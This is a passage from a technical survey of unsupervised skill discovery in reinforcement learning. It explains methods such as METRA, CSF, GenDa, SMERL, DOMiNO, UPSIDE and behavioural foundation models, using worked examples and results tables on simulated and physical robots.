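The distance between φ(x) and φ(y) is the same in both directions, but travel time often isn't. Suppose a robot can drop from a ledge in 5 steps but needs 60 to climb back. The constraint has to hold in both directions, so φ can place the top and bottom of the ledge at most 5 apart. The limit is still 5 if the robot cannot climb back at all. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) includes a short proof that no symmetric distance can represent such travel times exactly.

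Park and colleagues suggest using a *quasimetric*, a distance that may differ by direction, but leave it for later work because movements in their test environments were mostly reversible. *Learning The Minimum Action Distance* (2025) reviews several quasimetrics that a network can learn.

Setting ψ(z) = z is also restrictive, because it rewards only straight-line movement through the representation. The agent's path across the floor can still curve, because φ need not be linear. Park and colleagues suggest returning to the fuller objective with a learned ψ, and they note that this objective resembles contrastive learning.

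### A mutual-information account of METRA

In *Can a MISL Fly?* (MISL stands for mutual information skill learning), Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) argue that mutual information can explain most of METRA's success after all. They analyse the constraint, the representation and the policy reward separately.

Enforcing a rule for every pair of neighbouring states would normally require a separate multiplier for each pair, but METRA uses one for all of them. Zheng and colleagues conclude that METRA therefore limits only the average squared change in φ, and they prove that this average is exactly 1 for the best representation. After training METRA on the Ant for 20 million steps, they measured an average of 0.9884 over 10,000 sampled steps. The individual values were spread out, so the rule did not hold for every step.

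Their analysis leaves out ε because it is so small, but the cap has a large effect. Suppose the squared change is 0.5 in one step and 1.5 in another. The average is 1, which their version of the constraint allows. In METRA's algorithm, however, the first step's slack counts as only 0.001, while the second step's excess of 0.5 counts in full, so λ rises. The algorithm therefore pushes every step towards the limit, although the measurements show that training did not enforce the limit exactly.

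For the representation, Zheng and colleagues start from a lower bound on the information that a step gives about the skill. With δ = φ(s′) − φ(s),

I(S, S′; Z) ≥ E[δ·z] − E[ln E_z′ e^(δ·z′)].

The first term is large when the change in φ matches the code that produced it. The second penalizes the change for matching codes z′ drawn at random. For small changes, the penalty is approximately ‖δ‖²/(2d), where d is the number of dimensions of φ. METRA's penalty also grows with ‖δ‖², so its representation loss approximates this contrastive bound. In a two-dimensional test, the measured slope was 0.23, close to the predicted 0.25. Approximating the bound this way requires λ = 1/(2d), whereas METRA adjusts λ during training.

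The policy reward is δ·z, the first term without the penalty. The table shows the difference for two equally likely codes, +1 and −1, when every step changes φ in the right direction.

| Change in φ | δ·z | Penalty | Bound on the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 2.31 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 9.31 | 0.69 |

The bound levels off at ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the maximum for two skills. If the policy received the full bound as its reward, a change of 10 would give almost the same reward as a change of 3. Zheng and colleagues therefore call the penalty an "anti-exploration term". They interpret the remaining reward as approximately a lower bound on an *information bottleneck*, the information a step gives about the skill minus the information δ keeps about the step.

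### Contrastive Successor Features

The analysis led to a simpler method, Contrastive Successor Features (CSF). CSF trains φ on the contrastive bound directly, so it needs no multiplier. It keeps METRA's policy reward but learns to predict the total future change in φ as a vector. If an action is predicted to change φ by (3, 1) in total, its value is 3 for the code (1, 0) and 1 for the code (0, 1). The policy chooses actions with a high value for the current code.

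Zheng and colleagues tested CSF on METRA's five environments and on Robobin, in which a robot arm reaches for and pushes objects. CSF's coverage matched METRA's on four of the six, was much higher on Robobin and was lower on the quadruped. When the agents had to reach goals and stay there, CSF did better on the Ant but somewhat worse on the quadruped, humanoid and kitchen. Neither method performed consistently in a MiniHack game with randomly arranged rooms and corridors. Both methods were also sensitive to the number of dimensions in the skill code, CSF more so. The researchers used different numbers for different robots.

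They then changed one part at a time and measured coverage on the Ant:

- METRA did as well as before when the contrastive bound replaced its representation loss.
- CSF failed to discover skills when the policy reward included the anti-exploration term.
- CSF also failed when another formula replaced (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z in the bound, such as one in which a general network scores the two states together.

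### Does the distance do the work?

The first of these changes shows that METRA works without its explicit constraint, at least on the Ant. The second shows that maximising the usual bound on mutual information isn't enough. CSF uses mutual information to learn its representation, but it gives the policy a reward that can keep growing after the skills are perfectly recognisable.

CSF also limits how much φ can change in a step. Zheng and colleagues multiply the penalty by 5, because CSF explored less with a weight of 1 or below. In the two-code example with a weight of 1, the score keeps rising slightly as the change in φ grows, so the objective doesn't limit the change. With a weight of 5, the score is highest when each step changes φ by about 0.20, so the penalty acts as a soft version of METRA's rule, with 0.20 in place of 1. Since the change in φ over many steps is the sum of the changes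 in each step, states can be far apart in the representation only if they are many steps apart.

The form of the reward also matters because, with φ(s′) − φ(s), the rewards for swinging a leg forward and back add up to zero. A general network that scores pairs of states could reward both halves of the swing, so the robot could collect reward without going anywhere. Reizinger and colleagues give another argument for using differences. If φ(s) and φ(s′) each had to point along the code, they would have to point in the same direction or in opposite ones. When only their difference has to point that way, they can be close together but distinct. But the proof that CSF recovers the true state assumes that every change of state has the same length, so it can't explain why an agent would prefer large changes to small ones.

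The two explanations are therefore closer than they first appear, because both methods reward the net distance travelled in a representation that can change only so much per step. *Learning Temporal Distances* (2024) supports this reading by showing that contrastive successor features can provide a distance based on travel time. Mutual information alone gives poses the same score as walking. Limiting the change per step and rewarding net movement makes walking score higher, whether the limit comes from a multiplier or a contrastive loss.

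The choice of distance still matters. LSD gives the policy the same kind of reward as METRA but measures distance in the state's own units, and it failed when the observations were images. The evidence for the contrastive explanation is narrower, because Zheng and colleagues tested changes to individual components only on the Ant, where the policy receives the state directly instead of images.

### Reusing experience and starting elsewhere

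METRA learns little from each step of experience. On the image-based quadruped and humanoid, it made one update for every 16 steps. Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, trace part of the problem to how METRA reuses stored experience. It labels each stored episode with the code that produced it, but the meaning of a code changes as φ and the policy learn. More frequent updates then fit the network to outdated labels.

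Their method, GenDa, gives old episodes new codes. Suppose an agent recorded an episode under the code (1, 0), and the current φ places its first state at (0, 0) and its last at (0, 5). GenDa relabels the episode with (0, 1), the direction from the first state to the last. Relabelling alone would let φ assign every episode nearly the same direction, so GenDa adds a term that spreads the directions out.

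GenDa also addresses a second weakness of METRA, whose agents always started from the same place. When the researchers moved the starting point, the same skill code produced different paths. GenDa trains the policy on a summary of the state that leaves out what φ already contains, mainly the robot's location or the background. Earlier researchers had removed the coordinates by hand for similar reasons. The table shows the share of goals that a controller reached using each method's skills.

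| Task | CSF | METRA | GenDa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, usual start | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Humanoid, random start | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| Humanoid, hard maze | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| Quadruped, usual start | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Quadruped, random start | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Dog, usual start | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Fish, usual start | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Humanoid with images, random start | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

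With a random start, METRA's success rate on the humanoid fell from 52% to 4%, so the distance its skills covered during practice was a poor guide to how well a controller could reuse them. GenDa also needed less experience. After 2 million practice steps instead of 10 million, its humanoid skills reached 73% of goals from the usual start and 77% from random starts. It was less robust to visual changes. When the quadruped's floor had unfamiliar solid colours, GenDa kept 81% of its coverage, compared with 41% without the summary, but it kept only 62% with unfamiliar colour gradients.

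### Precise and repeated movements

GenDa still rewards distance in time, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that this encourages large movements and makes precise manipulation harder to learn. But METRA's skills can still be useful for handling objects. *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026) found that a robot arm using skills from METRA closed a box in 81% of trials and pushed a coffee cup to its target in 76%, compared with 59% and 62% using skills from DIAYN.

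Cathomen and colleagues describe a variant of METRA that rewards each change in φ for matching the code's length as well as its direction, so the code also sets the speed. For a code of length 0.5, the target change per step is half that for a code of length 1.

*Periodic Skill Discovery* (2025) adds a second variable that sets how long a movement takes to repeat. When it is combined with METRA, the first variable determines where the robot goes and the second determines how quickly it repeats its gait. This gives the agent a reason to learn repeated movements, which METRA alone rewards only if they take the robot somewhere.

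## Explicit limits on what skills may do

LSD, CSD and METRA limit how much the representation φ may change from one state to another, but the policy may still do anything, including falling over or hitting the table. Other methods limit the behaviour by requiring every skill to meet a standard, such as a minimum return or a maximum risk of damage, and look for variety among the skills that meet it.

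### Constrained Markov decision processes

A *constrained Markov decision process* is a Markov decision process with a cost c for each step and a budget d for the total. The agent has to

maximise J(π) subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d,

where J is the objective, such as the return or a measure of diversity. Minimum requirements fit the same form, because a return of at least 90 is the same as a negative return of at most −90.

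The usual method trains the policy to maximise J − λ(C − d), where C is the expected total cost and λ is a Lagrange multiplier. After each round, λ changes by C − d times a small step size, but never drops below zero. Suppose the budget d is 5, λ is 2 and the step size is 0.1. A policy with a cost of 8 exceeds the budget, so λ rises to 2.3 and costs count for more in the next round. If the cost then drops to 4, λ falls to 2.2.

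The budget applies to an average, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that it doesn't guarantee safety in any single run. A robot that has ten accidents in one episode and none in the next 99 averages 0.1 accidents per episode, as does one that has an accident every tenth episode. Approximation errors can also push the average over the budget. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks with hazards, methods with a multiplier still kept to their limits more consistently than Constrained Policy Optimization, which restricts how much each update can change the policy.

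### Choosing among three sets of policies

Suppose an agent could learn any one of three sets of policies, and every policy in a set has the same return.

| Set | Diversity | Return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 40 |
| B | 1.2 | 92 |
| C | 0.4 | 100 |

If the designer requires at least 90% of the best return, A is excluded. B is more diverse than C, so the agent should choose B.

Maximising diversity + λ × return can give the same answer. With λ = 0.05, the totals are 4.0 for A, 5.8 for B and 5.4 for C. B beats A when 52λ > 0.8 and beats C when 8λ < 0.8, so any λ between about 0.015 and 0.1 selects B.

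Without this table, a designer would have to find that range by trial and error, and the range depends on the units of the returns. If all the returns were ten times larger, the range would be 0.0015 to 0.01, and λ = 0.05 would select C, but the 90% requirement would still select B.

With the requirement in place, λ adjusts automatically. At λ = 0 the agent prefers A, whose return is too low, so λ rises. Once λ passes 0.015, the agent prefers B, which exceeds the requirement, so λ falls again. It eventually hovers around 0.015, where A and B have the same total. Fixing λ at 0.015 in ordinary training would therefore not reliably produce B. Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022) call this mistake the "scalarization fallacy" in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*.

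Sometimes no fixed weight works. If B's diversity were 0.5, it would beat A only with λ above 0.029 and C only with λ below 0.0125. B would still be the right choice under the 90% requirement, but a procedure that adjusts λ could also miss it by switching between A and C. The theory behind such procedures assumes a convex problem, which rules out such gaps. Zahavy and colleagues acknowledge that maximising diversity isn't a convex problem and rely on experiments instead.

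### As many recognisable skills as possible

DIAYN makes a fixed number of skills as recognisable as it can. *Direct then Diffuse* (Kamienny, Tarbouriech and colleagues, 2021) introduces UPSIDE, which instead learns as many skills as it can while requiring each to be recognisable enough that the discriminator gives it an average probability of at least 0.8.

Each skill first heads for a region and then takes random steps there, and only the states in the random part count towards the 0.8. Suppose two skills aim for different points in a corridor, and their random steps spread them evenly over a 2-metre stretch centred on each point. If the points are d metres apart, the average probability is 0.5 + d/4, so they must be at least 1.2 metres apart. The random steps thus determine how far apart the skills must be, which mutual information alone does not. But if the steps covered only 2 centimetres,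 a distance of 1.2 centimetres would be enough, so a robot whose random actions barely move it could still meet the requirement with skills that reach similar poses.

UPSIDE needs no multiplier, because it can add and remove skills:

1. Train a few skills from the same starting region.
2. If they all reach 0.8, add another and train again.
3. If they don't, remove the least recognisable one and train again, until the rest pass.
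4. Keep the skills that passed, and repeat the process from the region where one of them ends.

The search in steps 2 and 3 can stop at the first failure, because adding a skill never makes it easier for all the skills to pass. Step 4 builds a tree of skills that reaches further and further from the start.

Kamienny and colleagues tested UPSIDE in two mazes divided into 100 squares. The table shows how many squares the learned skills reached.

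| Method | Maze with bottlenecks | U-shaped maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 29.2 | 23.3 |
| DIAYN, 50 skills | 30.0 | 25.3 |
| DIAYN with UPSIDE's limit | 18.0 | 15.7 |
| DIAYN with a tree of skills | 38.3 | 49.7 |
| UPSIDE without the tree, 50 skills | 51.3 | 57.3 |
| UPSIDE | 85.7 | 71.3 |

On its own, the limit did worse than random actions. It scored about the same as DIAYN with ten skills, presumably because few skills met the standard. Most of the improvement came from the random steps and the tree. However, the tree depends on the limit, because an agent can only build on skills that reliably end in the same region.

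In the robot experiments, the discriminator received only the robot's position, as with the x-y prior. On the half-cheetah and a two-legged walker, DIAYN's skills made the robot fall on its back. UPSIDE's skills made it travel forwards and backwards while lying on its back. By UPSIDE's standard, these skills were a success because they were recognisable and covered more ground.

### Different ways to do the same task

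Other methods allow only skills that achieve a good return on a task. These methods need a task reward, so they are not fully unsupervised. They use diversity to choose among policies with almost equal returns.

SMERL, from Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, first trains an ordinary agent to estimate the best possible return. It then trains several skills with the reward

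r = task reward + 10 × DIAYN's reward,

but pays the second part only if the skill's return is within 10% of the estimate. If the estimate is 1,000, a skill with a return of 920 gets the bonus and one with 890 gets only the task reward. With five perfectly recognisable skills, the bonus is 10 × ln 5 ≈ 16 per step.

The agent learns several skills so that it has alternatives when something changes. Kumar and colleagues trained five skills for a half-cheetah that had to reach a goal, then briefly pushed against one of its joints. The agent tried each skill once and kept the best. The table shows the returns from one training run; values closer to zero are better.

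| Force | Skill 1 | Skill 2 | Skill 3 | Skill 4 | Skill 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −86 | −87 | −133 | −77 | −72 |
| 300 | −223 | −357 | −398 | −1,239 | −424 |
| 500 | −869 | −528 | −284 | −1,196 | −670 |

Skill 3 was the worst without the push and the best under the strongest push shown here, so an agent that kept only the skill that did best without the push would have discarded Skill 3. Across three robots and three kinds of disturbance, SMERL was at least as robust as ordinary training. Simply adding DIAYN's reward to the task reward did better when the walker's motors failed, but was less consistent in the other tests.

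SMERL can prepare an agent for a change only if the best solution after the change was already nearly the best before it. Suppose three paths through a forest have returns of 100, 93 and 70. With a 10% margin, the agent learns the first two. If fallen trees block both, it has never practised the third. A wider margin would include that path, but when Kumar and colleagues tried margins of 10%, 20% and 30% on the half-cheetah, 10% gave the most robust skills.

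DOMiNO, the method by Zahavy and colleagues, replaces SMERL's on-off bonus with a multiplier for each policy. One policy receives only the task reward, and its return sets the standard. The others have to reach a chosen share of it, usually 90%. Diversity is the distance between the policies' average features, such as joint positions and speeds. With ψᵢ for the average features of policy i and ψⱼ for those of its nearest neighbour, the diversity reward is

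r = φ(s)·(ψᵢ − ψⱼ),

where φ(s) contains the features of the current state. If the only feature is the height of the left foot, and the two averages are 0.3 and 0.1 metres, policy i receives 0.2 times the height of its foot and so learns to lift it higher. A second version multiplies this reward by 1 − (ℓ/ℓ₀)³, where ℓ is the distance to the nearest policy and ℓ₀ is a target. The factor is 0.875 at half the target distance, 0 at the target and negative beyond it, so the designer can also choose how different the policies should be.

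Given a reward for standing, a simulated walker learned to stand on both legs or on either one, to spread its legs and to stamp. Lowering the required share of the return made the policies steadily more diverse. With a fixed weight instead, the results jumped from diverse policies that did the task badly to good policies with little diversity. In altered environments, the agent tried each of its ten policies for ten episodes and kept the best. It did about as well as an ordinary agent when the changes were small, and its return was 1.5 to 2 times as high when they were larger.

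Requiring every skill to earn a near-best return also rules out many behaviours. URSA, the method that learned gaits on a real A1 robot, builds on *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (2024) and requires each skill to stay close to a chosen style of movement, with no minimum return. Grillotti and colleagues compared it in simulation with DOMiNiC, a relative of DOMiNO that learned eight near-best skills. URSA's skills covered four times as many combinations of average joint angles, and this variety helped them cope better when a joint in an upper leg failed. DOMiNiC did better when whole legs failed, because good performance before the damage mattered more in that case.

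### Safety limits without a task reward

A safety limit doesn't need a task reward, because some outcomes are bad whatever the task. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, trained a simulated robot with two arms to handle a box on a table. They counted a state as unsafe if

- a joint went beyond 95% of its range
- a joint turned faster than 10 radians per second
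- a contact force on the robot reached 100 newtons
- a hand moved faster than 2 metres per second
- the box left the area the robot could reach.

The agent maximised LSD's skill reward while keeping the probability of an unsafe state below a limit ε. To see trouble coming, it learned a *safety critic*, a network that estimates

Q(s, a) = 1 if s is unsafe, and otherwise γ × the average of Q(s′, a′).

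With γ = 0.9, an action certain to lead to an unsafe state two steps later has a value of 0.9² = 0.81. If the chance is only 10%, the value is 0.081. This still exceeds the threshold ε = 0.05 by 0.031, so the policy receives a penalty of λ × 0.031.

Training used 16,000 simulated robots in parallel, and each episode ran three skills in sequence so that switching between skills would be safe too. With the limit, the robot moved the box without excessive force, but without it the robot kept pushing the box out of reach and pressing too hard. Changing how long each skill ran made little difference to safety. In episodes longer than those in training, the share without a violation fell gradually but stayed above 90%.

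The limit didn't noticeably reduce the skill reward, although Kim and colleagues doubt that this would hold for other objectives and robots. In later tasks, controllers that had to turn the box, move it or do both learned faster with the safe skills than with skills learned without the limit, even though they received no further information about safety. The researchers suggest that the limit left fewer behaviours to search through. Controllers that used the skills learned without it committed a safety violation in almost every episode.

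URSA combines a safety limit with its requirement to follow a chosen style, and it gives safety priority. Its two multipliers, λ₁ for style and λ₂ for safety, stay between 0 and 1 and determine three weights:

| What the weight applies to | Weight |
|---|---|
| Safety | λ₂ |
| Following the chosen style | λ₁(1 − λ₂) |
| Task reward | (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) |

When λ₂ = 1, only safety counts. When both multipliers are 0.5, safety has a weight of 0.5 and the other two objectives have 0.25 each. Networks set the multipliers separately for each state and skill, so the robot can prioritise staying upright during a stumble and then return to its gait.

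### Limits that keep skills apart

Two methods from 2024 reward coverage instead and add a constraint to stop all the skills from covering the same states. *Constrained Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) proposes CIM, which rewards H(S | Z), the term that mutual information subtracts. In the earlier 10 × 10 grid, H(S | Z) was 3.22 nats for four skills that each roamed over a quarter of the grid. Without a constraint, the reward would be highest if every skill roamed over the whole grid, at ln 100 ≈ 4.61 nats, and the skills would then be identical. CIM therefore requires the learned representation to align with the skill codes, which keeps the skills distinguishable.

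CIM needed 20 million steps on the Ant, where LSD had needed 400 million. It also adapted better to the walker tasks in *URLB* than the other methods in the paper's comparison. An exploration bonus can distract agents that have a task reward from the start, so a second version for these agents uses a multiplier to adjust the bonus's weight during training.

Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) proposed Constrained Ensemble Exploration, which divides the visited states into clusters and assigns one to each skill. Each skill explores outwards from its own cluster, with a reward based on the distance to neighbouring states in that cluster. If two skills later spread into the same area, the method divides the area between them and trains each skill to stay out of the other's part.

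Bai and colleagues prove that exploring the parts separately doesn't reduce total coverage. If n clusters contain equally many states and each skill visits its own cluster evenly, the entropy of all visits combined is the entropy within a cluster plus ln n. For four quarters of the grid, this gives 3.22 + 1.39 = 4.61 nats, the maximum for the whole grid. The skills did well on the *URLB* tasks, but the proof treats all states alike, so a cluster of similar poses counts as much as a cluster of places.

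### What remains within the limit

A limit only rules out unacceptable behaviour, so the objective still has to select useful skills from what remains. A robot can meet all five of Kim and colleagues' safety conditions by holding still in a suitable pose. If they had used DIAYN's reward instead of LSD's, a set of slightly different safe poses could have earned the maximum reward. URSA has a similar weakness because it gives the same priority to skills that barely move the robot as to effective gaits.

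A tighter limit can rule out more useless behaviour, but it also rules out useful behaviour. In the example with three sets of policies, requiring 40% of the best return selects A, 90% selects B and 95% selects C, so diversity falls from 2.0 to 1.2 to 0.4. If no policy can meet the limit, λ keeps rising until diversity has almost no weight. Cathomen and colleagues observe that attempts to make skill discovery safer often trade off safety against diversity and the ability to handle larger problems. Kim and colleagues' safe skills made learning faster, which is evidence that this trade-off isn't inevitable, at least when the forbidden states are of no use to the later tasks.

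Someone also has to know what the limit should be. Kim and colleagues chose five thresholds, Grillotti and colleagues specified the safe states by hand, and SMERL and DOMiNO need a complete task reward. This brings back some of the work that unsupervised learning was supposed to avoid. However, a safety rule is usually easier to justify than a reward because the same rule can apply to many tasks.

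Agents can learn some limits from data, with mixed results. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025) uses unsupervised skills to collect examples of reaching a goal and breaking a constraint, and trains a network to predict violations. The agent tended to get stuck on a forbidden block, so the researchers had to add a penalty for violations and a bonus for reaching the goal, which required knowing the constraint and the goal in advance.

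*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) infers limits from recordings of experts. In one test, two established methods for doing this had safety costs of about 63, higher than an agent with no limits. The paper's own method, SafeQIL, reduced the cost to 34, 30% below the agent with no limits. In another test it cut the cost by 76%, but its task reward was slightly negative. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) and *COLLIE* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2026) instead use human judgements of the behaviour during training, so nobody has to write the rule down beforehand.

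## Guidance from people, recordings and other tasks

If useful and useless behaviours earn the same intrinsic reward, the information that separates them may have to come from outside the agent. Older methods supply it through coordinates and limits chosen by a designer. Newer methods draw on people's reactions, language models, recorded movements or a few sample tasks. An agent that needs as much guidance as a reward function for every task would gain little from practising without one.

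### Choosing between two behaviours

People can often recognise good behaviour without being able to write a rule for it. In preference-based learning, a person watches two short segments of behaviour and picks the better one. A *reward model*, a network that gives each step a score, learns to predict these choices. The usual formula is

P(person picks segment 1) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂),

where R₁ and R₂ are the total scores of the two segments. With R₁ = 2 and R₂ = 1, the model gives the first segment a probability of 73%. If the person picks the second, training lowers R₁ and raises R₂.

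*Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* first trains the agent on a distance-based skill reward alone, then adds α times the model's score to that reward. A higher α generally makes the skills more acceptable to people but less varied. Because a fixed α is hard to choose, the method learns several trade-offs instead of one.

Pairwise choices work less well when people want several kinds of behaviour, since there is no sensible answer to whether a good run is better than a good jump. The question can name a behaviour ("which is the better jump?"), but this only works if at least one segment shows something like a jump. With four equally common kinds of behaviour, two random segments have a 1 − (3/4)² ≈ 44% chance of including one. With 16 kinds, the chance is only 12%. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, prove that the chance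 of a useful answer is roughly inversely proportional to the number of kinds. The chance doesn't fall if people instead name the behaviour they see.

Their method, SRSD, works as follows:

1. The agent practises with rewards for coverage and recognisable skills, much as in CIC.
2. A person labels short segments with a kind of behaviour, such as "running", or as irrelevant.
3. A network learns to predict the labels.
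4. Part of each skill code specifies one of the wanted kinds, and the skill receives an extra reward of ln p, where p is the predicted probability of that kind.

A running skill that the network classifies as running with 90% probability receives a reward of −0.11 per step, compared with −1.61 at 20%. Dividing the codes equally among the wanted kinds of behaviour keeps the skills from all converging on the easiest kind. The network's predictions also help to choose which segments people see. On the hopper, 2% of randomly chosen segments showed a wanted behaviour, and using the predictions raised the share above 50%.

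With 1,400 simulated labels, SRSD usually did better after fine-tuning than methods without feedback. With only 40, its skills still scored higher before fine-tuning than those of ComSD, an unsupervised method. In a simpler test, where a point had to travel to four sectors of a room, the paper's own authors, who knew the task well, gave 400 labels in about 20 minutes. The resulting skills were similar to those from simulated labels, although the two sets of labels disagreed 30% of the time. In the robot experiments, the desired behaviours were also the later test tasks, which gave SRSD an advantage over methods that had to prepare for any task.

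### Making forty labels go further

COLLIE, the method by Luan and colleagues, needs no reward model. It learns a METRA-style representation φ, in which states a few time steps apart must lie close together. Such states are usually about equally desirable, so a label on one state also says something about its neighbours. People mark segments as bad (0), neutral (1) or good (2), and COLLIE computes a weight w(s) for any other state from its distance to the nearest state with each label. The weight multiplies METRA's reward:

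r = w(s) (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z.

Suppose a state is at distance 0 from a good example, 2 from a neutral one and 3 from a bad one. Their labels (2, 1 and 0) get shares proportional to e⁰, e⁻² and e⁻³, so w ≈ 0.84 × 2 + 0.11 × 1 + 0.04 × 0 ≈ 1.80. Swapping the good and bad examples lowers w to about 0.20, so the same movement gets about a ninth of the reward.

Luan and colleagues tested this on an Ant that was supposed to stay in the north or avoid a hole. They counted the safe floor squares it entered and subtracted the unsafe ones. A programmed rule supplied the labels, each covering 20 steps.

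| Guidance | Stay in the north | Avoid the hole |
|---|---|---|
| None (METRA) | −1,426 | 1,179 |
| 10 labels | 801 | 766 |
| 20 labels | 1,036 | 830 |
| 40 labels | 1,333 | 1,149 |
| Weights written by hand | 1,381 | 1,296 |

Forty three-way labels, which contain at most 40 × log₂ 3 ≈ 63 bits of information, worked nearly as well as hand-written weights for keeping the Ant in the north. Most of the structure came from METRA's distance, which the agent learned without help. But METRA already scored well on the hole task, and adding ten labels made the result considerably worse, perhaps because they also discouraged the Ant from entering safe areas.

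### Language models as judges

A language model can supply some of these judgements instead of a person. *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (Rho, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses one to describe each state in words. A second model turns the descriptions into vectors, and the distance between two states is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors. This distance replaces d in the Lipschitz constraint, so the agent gets more reward for reaching states with different descriptions.

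The user's prompt determines which differences count. With one prompt, the language model described only the distance between a robot arm and an object until the object moved, and then only how far the object had moved. Waving the arm without getting closer to the object left the description unchanged, so the measured difference was 0. Another prompt led the arm to move only the edible objects on a table, a banana and a can of meat, and not the other two. A person writes the prompt and the program that translates the simulator's numbers into sentences for the language model.

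*Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler signal. Its method, FoG, multiplies METRA's reward by 1 in desirable states and by 0 in undesirable ones. When the agent observes numbers, ChatGPT or Claude writes the rule that separates the two. For a half-cheetah that shouldn't flip over, the rule checks whether the body has tilted by more than 90 degrees. When the agent observes images, CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, checks whether each image is closer to "agent flips over" or "agent stands normally".

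With image observations, METRA's half-cheetah flipped over in more than 70% of episodes. DoDont, which learns from demonstration videos, reduced this to somewhat over 35%, and FoG had the lowest rate while covering a similar distance. An agent trained only on the language-guided scores failed to learn useful movement, so the scores supplement METRA's skill objective but do not replace it. When the rule was easy to write, such as avoiding one part of the floor, a hand-written version did better than FoG.

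### Recordings of experts

Recordings show which states a competent agent visits. In *Learning Task Agnostic Skills with Data-driven Guidance*, Klemsdal, Herland and Murad (2021) collected ten expert runs of 1,000 steps and trained a classifier to distinguish the expert's states from those of a random agent. The classifier first compressed each state into three or five numbers. They kept only this compression step and gave DIAYN's discriminator only the compressed states. The agent's skills therefore had to differ in ways that distinguish experts from random agents, though the agent didn't have to imitate the expert.

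The table shows how far the furthest-moving of 50 skills travelled in each direction, averaged over five training runs.

| Robot | DIAYN: back / forward | With five numbers: back / forward |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | −9.7 / 76.6 | −129.0 / 121.2 |
| Hopper | −1.0 / 3.7 | −3.1 / 7.0 |
| Ant | −0.3 / 0.3 | −0.5 / 0.3 |

Knowing which states experts visit removed some useless differences between skills but kept others. On the half-cheetah, the extremes improved much more than the typical skill, and the middle half of the skills still ended within about 7 units of the start. On the Ant, the compressed state included the speeds of the robot's eight joints as well as its forward speed. Twitching a joint is easier than walking, so the agent could learn skills that the discriminator could distinguish without going anywhere.

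Recordings can also provide the skills themselves. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) divides recordings of *Minecraft* and a similar game into skills without data on the player's actions or rewards. The method groups frames that look alike and penalises frequent switches between groups. It then replaces each repeated sequence with a single symbol. For example, if X stands for "collect wood, build bench", then "collect wood, build bench, collect stone, collect wood, build bench" becomes "X, collect stone, X". Someone still has to specify the maximum number of skills, and each task used 500 recordings.

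### Humanoids trained on human motion

Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, used recordings on a much larger scale. Their model, Meta Motivo, controls a simulated humanoid and can take on a new task without further training. It relies on a *forward-backward representation*, two networks that together predict which states a policy will visit:

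discounted visits to s′ ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′) × (share of s′ in the stored experience).

F describes what follows from taking action a in state s under code z, and B describes the state that the robot might reach. Given a new reward function, the code for the task is

z = average of r(s) B(s) over stored states,

and the policy favours actions with a high F(s, a, z)·z.

Suppose half the stored states show the robot standing, with B = (1, 0), and half show it lying down, with B = (0, 1). With γ = 0.9, discounted visits add up to 10. An action with F = (16, 4) leads to 16 × ½ = 8 visits to standing states and 2 to lying states. If the reward is 1 for standing and 0 for lying down, the code is z = (½, 0) and the action's value is F·z = 8. An action with F = (6, 14) has a value of 3, so the policy chooses the first. The user can also set z to the B of a pose to make the robot reach it, or to the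 average B over a recording's states to make the robot imitate the recording.

With enough dimensions and data covering every state, this could work for any reward. With limited dimensions, the training objective hardly favours useful policies over useless ones, and it can produce a few policies that do badly on later tasks. Tirinzoni and colleagues therefore add a discriminator, which estimates the probability D that a state and code come from a recording rather than from the agent. The agent receives a bonus of ln[D/(1 − D)], which is 1.39 when D = 0.8 and −1.39 when D = 0.2. The recordings comprised 8,902 motions totalling about 29 hours, without labels or information about the forces involved.

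On average, Meta Motivo reached 73.4% of the performance of the best specialised methods, including 61% on 45 reward functions. Fifty people compared its movements with those of agents trained separately on each task. On the reward-based tasks, the two succeeded about equally often, but people judged Meta Motivo more human-like in 83% of cases and the specialised agents more human-like in 4%. Many ways of moving satisfy a reward for raising an arm, and training on the recordings makes the ones people use more likely.

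*BFM-Zero* transferred the approach to a physical Unitree G1 humanoid, using 40 recordings, each several minutes long, and penalties for movements that could damage the robot. With an extra 4 kg on its torso, the robot lost its balance on one leg within five seconds. After the researchers searched for a better code, without changing the networks, the robot stayed balanced for more than 15 seconds.

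Several papers from autumn 2026 address limitations of this family of models that people first had to recognise. *BFM-Zero* describes states relative to the body, so its goals leave out the robot's position and heading in the room. *BeJEPA* (2026) adds them. *P-BFM* (2026) lets the robot perceive the terrain, *I-BFM* (2026) includes objects and contacts so that rewards can refer to them, and *CrossBFM* (2026) shares one set of codes among different humanoid bodies.

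### Features from a few tasks

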